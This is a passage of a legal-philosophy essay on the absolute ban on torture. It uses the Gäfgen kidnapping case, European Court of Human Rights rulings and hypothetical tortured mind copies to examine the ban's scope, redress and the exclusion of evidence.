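Much of the ticking-bomb story was true in this case. Gäfgen was responsible for the crime and knew where the boy was, and the threat of pain quickly produced a true answer. This is evidence against the claim that coercion never works. But the boy had been dead for four days, so no answer could have saved him. It is also unclear whether Gäfgen would have talked without the threat. Daschner had ordered the use of force the evening before and twice that morning, and his heads of department had resisted. They wanted to keep questioning Gäfgen and confront him with the boy's family, but Daschner went to Ennigkeit instead.

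In December 2004 a German court convicted Ennigkeit of coercion and Daschner of inciting him to it. The judges rejected the defence of necessity, which Israel allows its interrogators, because the German constitution makes human dignity inviolable and permits nobody to weigh it against other interests. But the sentences were very light. Ennigkeit received a suspended fine of 3,600 euros and Daschner one of 10,800, which they would have to pay only if they committed another offence while on probation. The judges took into account that the two had wanted only to save the boy, that they were exhausted, and that Daschner had recorded his order in the police file the same day. They counted it against Daschner that he had not acted on impulse. He later became head of the police department for technology, logistics and administration.

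Gäfgen, by then serving a life sentence for murder, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The judges found that the threat was inhuman treatment. They said that fear of torture can itself be mental torture, but that this threat wasn't cruel enough to qualify. They accepted that the officers were trying to save a child, but held that this made no difference because Article 3 applies whatever the prisoner has done and whoever's life is at risk. Ast, in *The Gäfgen Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights*, agrees with the court but notes that the question remains controversial in Germany and elsewhere.

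The officers' wish to save the boy may still have helped lead the court to class their threat as inhuman treatment rather than torture. To decide how serious ill-treatment is, the court considers its purpose, the motives behind it and the tension of the moment, as well as its duration and effects. Article 3 bans inhuman treatment and torture equally absolutely, but the classification can affect what evidence a court may use later.

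The judges found a violation even though Gäfgen had given them no medical evidence of lasting psychological harm and his interrogation under threat had lasted about ten minutes. Under the American statute, by contrast, a threat is torture only if it causes prolonged mental harm.

The judges also held, by eleven votes to six, that Germany had not done enough to put the violation right. They described the fines as almost token and manifestly disproportionate to the offence, and had serious doubts about Daschner's new post. The German courts had also gone more than three years without deciding the merits of Gäfgen's compensation claim. The six dissenters thought Germany had done enough by admitting the violation and convicting the officers, and wondered how severe a sentence would have satisfied the majority. Three judges in the majority doubted that harsher sentences would deter anyone. They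 thought the best remedy would have been to keep the evidence out of Gäfgen's trial.

Daschner had done almost exactly what Gross recommends. He broke the law in what he took to be an emergency, wrote down what he had done and let others judge him. The German judges were merciful, as Gross thinks the public might be. The Strasbourg majority objected that such mercy would not deter other officers. A European state therefore can't ban torture absolutely and then forgive every officer who breaks the ban for a sympathetic reason.

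### When two absolute duties seem to conflict

The legal scholar Steven Greer has used the Frankfurt case to question whether the ban can be absolute. If the boy had been alive, tied up and freezing in a hut, his kidnapper would have been subjecting him to inhuman treatment. Article 3 forbids the state to inflict such treatment and also requires it to protect people from private individuals who do. Greer argues that if the boy's right and Gäfgen's right are both absolute, the police can't respect both, so one of them must have an exception, and he sees no reason why it should be the boy's.

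Natasa Mavronicola, another legal scholar, replies that the two duties differ in kind. The duty not to ill-treat people forbids certain acts, while the duty to protect them requires the state to take reasonable steps, which don't include torturing a suspect. Police who search every hut by every lake and question Gäfgen lawfully have done what they owe the boy, even if he dies. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly about the right to life, holding that states must protect life but that the Convention doesn't oblige them to do so by violating Article 3.

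A supporter of Greer can answer that this avoids the conflict only by deciding in advance which duty gives way. The boy then has an absolute right not to be tortured by the police, but a much weaker right to be saved from kidnappers. But there is a good reason for the difference, because a state can keep its duty not to torture towards everyone at once, whereas it can't protect everyone from every kidnapper.

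Waldron's defence of the ban depends less on how the duties are structured. He regards the ban as a symbol of a wider principle, that law should not work through brutality, and thinks many other legal protections depend on it. On his view, a state that tortured Gäfgen to rescue the boy would give up a principle on which the boy's own rights depend. This won't persuade people who value a rule only for the harm it prevents, since they will want to know how giving up the principle once would hurt anybody more than leaving the boy in the hut.

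Copies make a harder conflict possible. Suppose the law protects copies, and a police computer is torturing a thousand of them. The officer who started the program has died, and his assistant won't reveal the password that would stop it. The state can't claim that it is only failing to protect people from somebody else, because its own machine is inflicting the pain. It breaks the ban whether it does nothing or tortures the assistant. Defenders of an absolute ban can reply that the state got into this position only by breaking the ban. The state could also cut the power, but that might kill a thousand people if nobody had saved the copies' states.

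### Whom the ban protects

The Convention against Torture protects "a person", and under Article 3 of the European Convention "no one" may be subjected to torture. No court has decided whether these words cover a copy of a suspect's mind. This question matters more than any other in the scenario, as considering each possible answer shows.

If copies have the same protection as human beings, the police may not torture one, however many people the bomb threatens. A promise to reset the copy afterwards doesn't change this, because the pain is severe while the copy feels it, and Gäfgen's case shows that a violation doesn't require lasting harm.

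Resetting a copy after torturing it does not make the torture lawful, even if the reset removes every after-effect. Article 14 of the United Nations Convention entitles torture victims to redress, including rehabilitation that is as full as possible, and a government could claim that a reset rehabilitates the copy better than any doctor could. But the European Court of Human Rights holds that compensation alone is never enough when officials have deliberately ill-treated somebody, because they could then abuse prisoners with virtual impunity as long as the state paid. A reset would cost the state even less than compensation. It would also hinder the prompt and impartial investigation that the Convention requires, because it would erase the victim's memory of the crime, and an investigator would want to question the copy as the police had left it.

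Article 136a of the German code of criminal procedure, which the Frankfurt police broke, also forbids measures that impair an accused person's memory, even with his consent. If a copy counted as an accused person, the reset would be a prohibited method in its own right. The article also bans deception that impairs a suspect's freedom to decide, so the police could not stage a scene in a friend's flat to convince the copy that the attack was over.

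Even if the law protects the human original but not his copies, the police may have violated the ban if they scanned him by force. In *Jalloh v. Germany* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had subjected a man to inhuman and degrading treatment by forcing him to vomit up a bag of drugs he had swallowed. A forced brain scan could be at least as intrusive.

If the police make the original watch his copy scream, his own distress counts. The UN Convention, unlike the American statute, doesn't restrict mental suffering to a list of causes, so it doesn't matter whether the copy is legally another person. A Guatemalan case is similar in this respect. Officials showed a prisoner, Maritza Urrutia, photographs of people with signs of torture and told her that her family would find her in the same condition. In 2003 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that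 Guatemala had violated her rights, including rights under a regional treaty against torture.

But the police might make the copy from an old hospital scan and never tell the suspect about it. They would have taken his secret without causing him pain or fear, so he couldn't say that anyone had tortured him.

The last possibility is that the ban protects nobody involved. This might be the legal position if the bomber is dead and only his copies are left, or if he was an emulation himself. The police would then need no exception to the ban, so they would have no use for the ticking-bomb argument. They could burn a copy's simulated hands to find a bomb, to find a stolen bicycle, or for fun. A defender of torture who wins the argument this way gets permission to torture copies at any time, although he wanted it only for a rare emergency.

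A legislature could choose a partial ban, such as a law against cruelty to copies that allows exceptions, as animal cruelty laws often do for painful experiments. Officials would then have to weigh the copy's suffering against the lives at stake again, and someone would have to decide when an exception applied.

Under an absolute ban, a government that wants to torture copies gains nothing by describing the bomb, the deadline or the number of people in danger. It has to persuade a court that the ban doesn't cover copies, and those facts are irrelevant to whether it does.

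### Using the answer in court

Police who use torture to find the bomb in time may not care whether a judge hears how they found it. But prosecutors will want to convict the bomber, and the rules of evidence can prevent them from using what the police learned by torture.

Article 15 of the United Nations Convention requires states to keep statements made as a result of torture out of evidence in any proceedings, except to prove against an alleged torturer that the victim made them. The rule covers a statement by anyone, not just the defendant, so if copies are protected, a prosecutor couldn't use a tortured copy's confession against the original. But the article covers only statements, and does not mention physical evidence, such as a bomb or a body, that the police found because of one. The European Court of Human Rights notes that the UN Committee recommended in 1998 that Germany also exclude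 evidence obtained indirectly by torture, but that states do not agree on how far the rule should go. In 2008, South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal excluded a vehicle and a metal box because the police had found them by torturing an accomplice.

At Gäfgen's trial, the German judges excluded everything he had said to the police, a prosecutor and a judge since the threat. They reasoned that the threat had continued to affect him, because nobody had told him that his first confession couldn't be used. They admitted the body, the autopsy results and his car's tracks by the pond, because excluding them seemed disproportionate in a trial for a child's murder. After learning in court that his earlier statements couldn't be used, Gäfgen confessed again. On the second day he admitted killing the boy, and on the last day he admitted having planned to from the start.

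The Strasbourg judges used his case to settle a question that earlier cases had left open. The result is a rule with one weak spot:

| What the prosecution uses | Obtained by torture | Obtained by other ill-treatment that Article 3 bans |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | The trial is unfair | The trial is unfair |
| Physical evidence | The trial is unfair | The trial is unfair only if the ill-treatment affected the conviction or sentence |

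The court held, by eleven votes to six, that Gäfgen's trial had been fair. It reasoned that the conviction rested on his confession in court, and that the German judges had used the body and the tyre tracks only to check that he was telling the truth. The six dissenters (a different six from those who thought Germany had done enough) found this unrealistic. Gäfgen had confessed straight after failing to keep the evidence out, when he knew the judges would see the body he had led the police to. The dissenters also asked why the prosecution had needed the evidence if it had no effect on the outcome. Their argument seems stronger than the court's, although there was also strong evidence that did not result from the threat, including ransom money and a note about planning the crime, both found in his flat.

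Resets would make such rules much easier to evade. Suppose the police torture a copy until it names a cellar, reset it, and send in a courteous officer to ask the restored copy about cellars. The copy remembers no threat, so the threat can't still be influencing it, which was the German judges' reason for excluding Gäfgen's later confessions. Yet the officer knows what to ask only because a colleague tortured the same copy. To close this loophole, courts would have to consider what the police learned from the torture, as well as whether the prisoner still fears it.

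The police might also claim that they would have found the bomb anyway. American courts generally exclude physical evidence that a coerced confession leads to, but admit it if the police had an independent source or would inevitably have discovered it. A judge usually has to guess what would have happened. With copies, the police could start a fresh one, interview it patiently and show the judge that it gave the address without being hurt. This might make the evidence admissible, but it would also show that the torture had been unnecessary.

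### A copy's confession under the American constitution

An American court would treat a copy's confession differently depending on what it thought the copy was. Moritz College of Law considers several possibilities for Joe's confession in "White Christmas".

If the copy is an extension of Joe, his lawyer can invoke the Fifth Amendment, which bars the state from compelling anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) applies this protection to police questioning. If the copy isn't Joe, his lawyer can compare it to private papers, which the state can't force a defendant to produce if they amount to testimony. The author finds both arguments compelling but doubts that the present Supreme Court would accept either. The judges might compare the copy to software that predicts crime, or to a blood or handwriting sample, which the police can learn from only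 after somebody analyses it.

The comparison with blood fits the stored scan better than it fits the confession. Like a blood sample, a scan that nobody runs can't say anything. But the police got their evidence by running the scan and talking to the copy, which gave them a first-person account of a crime.

If the copy is a separate witness, Joe has a Sixth Amendment right to confront it in court. A judge might be reluctant to let a copy testify, so the author thinks it more likely that Matt, who drew out the confession, would appear as an expert, with the copy treated as his method of examining data. The choice of witness matters because the right covers only "testimonial" statements, generally those made mainly to accuse someone of a crime. The copy did not know it was helping a prosecution, so its words might not be testimonial and could be admitted more easily. Matt intended from the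 beginning to get a confession for the prosecution, so he would have to testify. On this reasoning, if the copy is the witness, deceiving it more thoroughly makes its words easier for the police to use.

A copy that reveals a bomb's location might have even less protection. In *Davis v. Washington* (2006), the Supreme Court held that answers are not testimonial when the main purpose of the questioning is to deal with an ongoing emergency. Joe's lawyer would do better to rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which the author doesn't discuss. American courts exclude coerced confessions under that guarantee. But the argument works only if the court accepts that the police coerced somebody, which again depends on whether it regards the copy as a person.

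At the end of the episode the police leave the copy in the cabin, running at a thousand years a minute. The Eighth Amendment forbids cruel and unusual punishments. Judges who think its meaning develops with society, like Thurgood Marshall, could extend it to a copy, but only if the public came to see a computer program as something that can suffer. Judges who keep to what the framers had in mind, like Antonin Scalia, almost certainly would not, and the author suspects that the framers would at best have considered a copy property. Even on Marshall's reading, the amendment concerns punishment, so it might help the copy that the police abandoned in the cabin after it confessed, but it would be much less use to one they were torturing to find a bomb.
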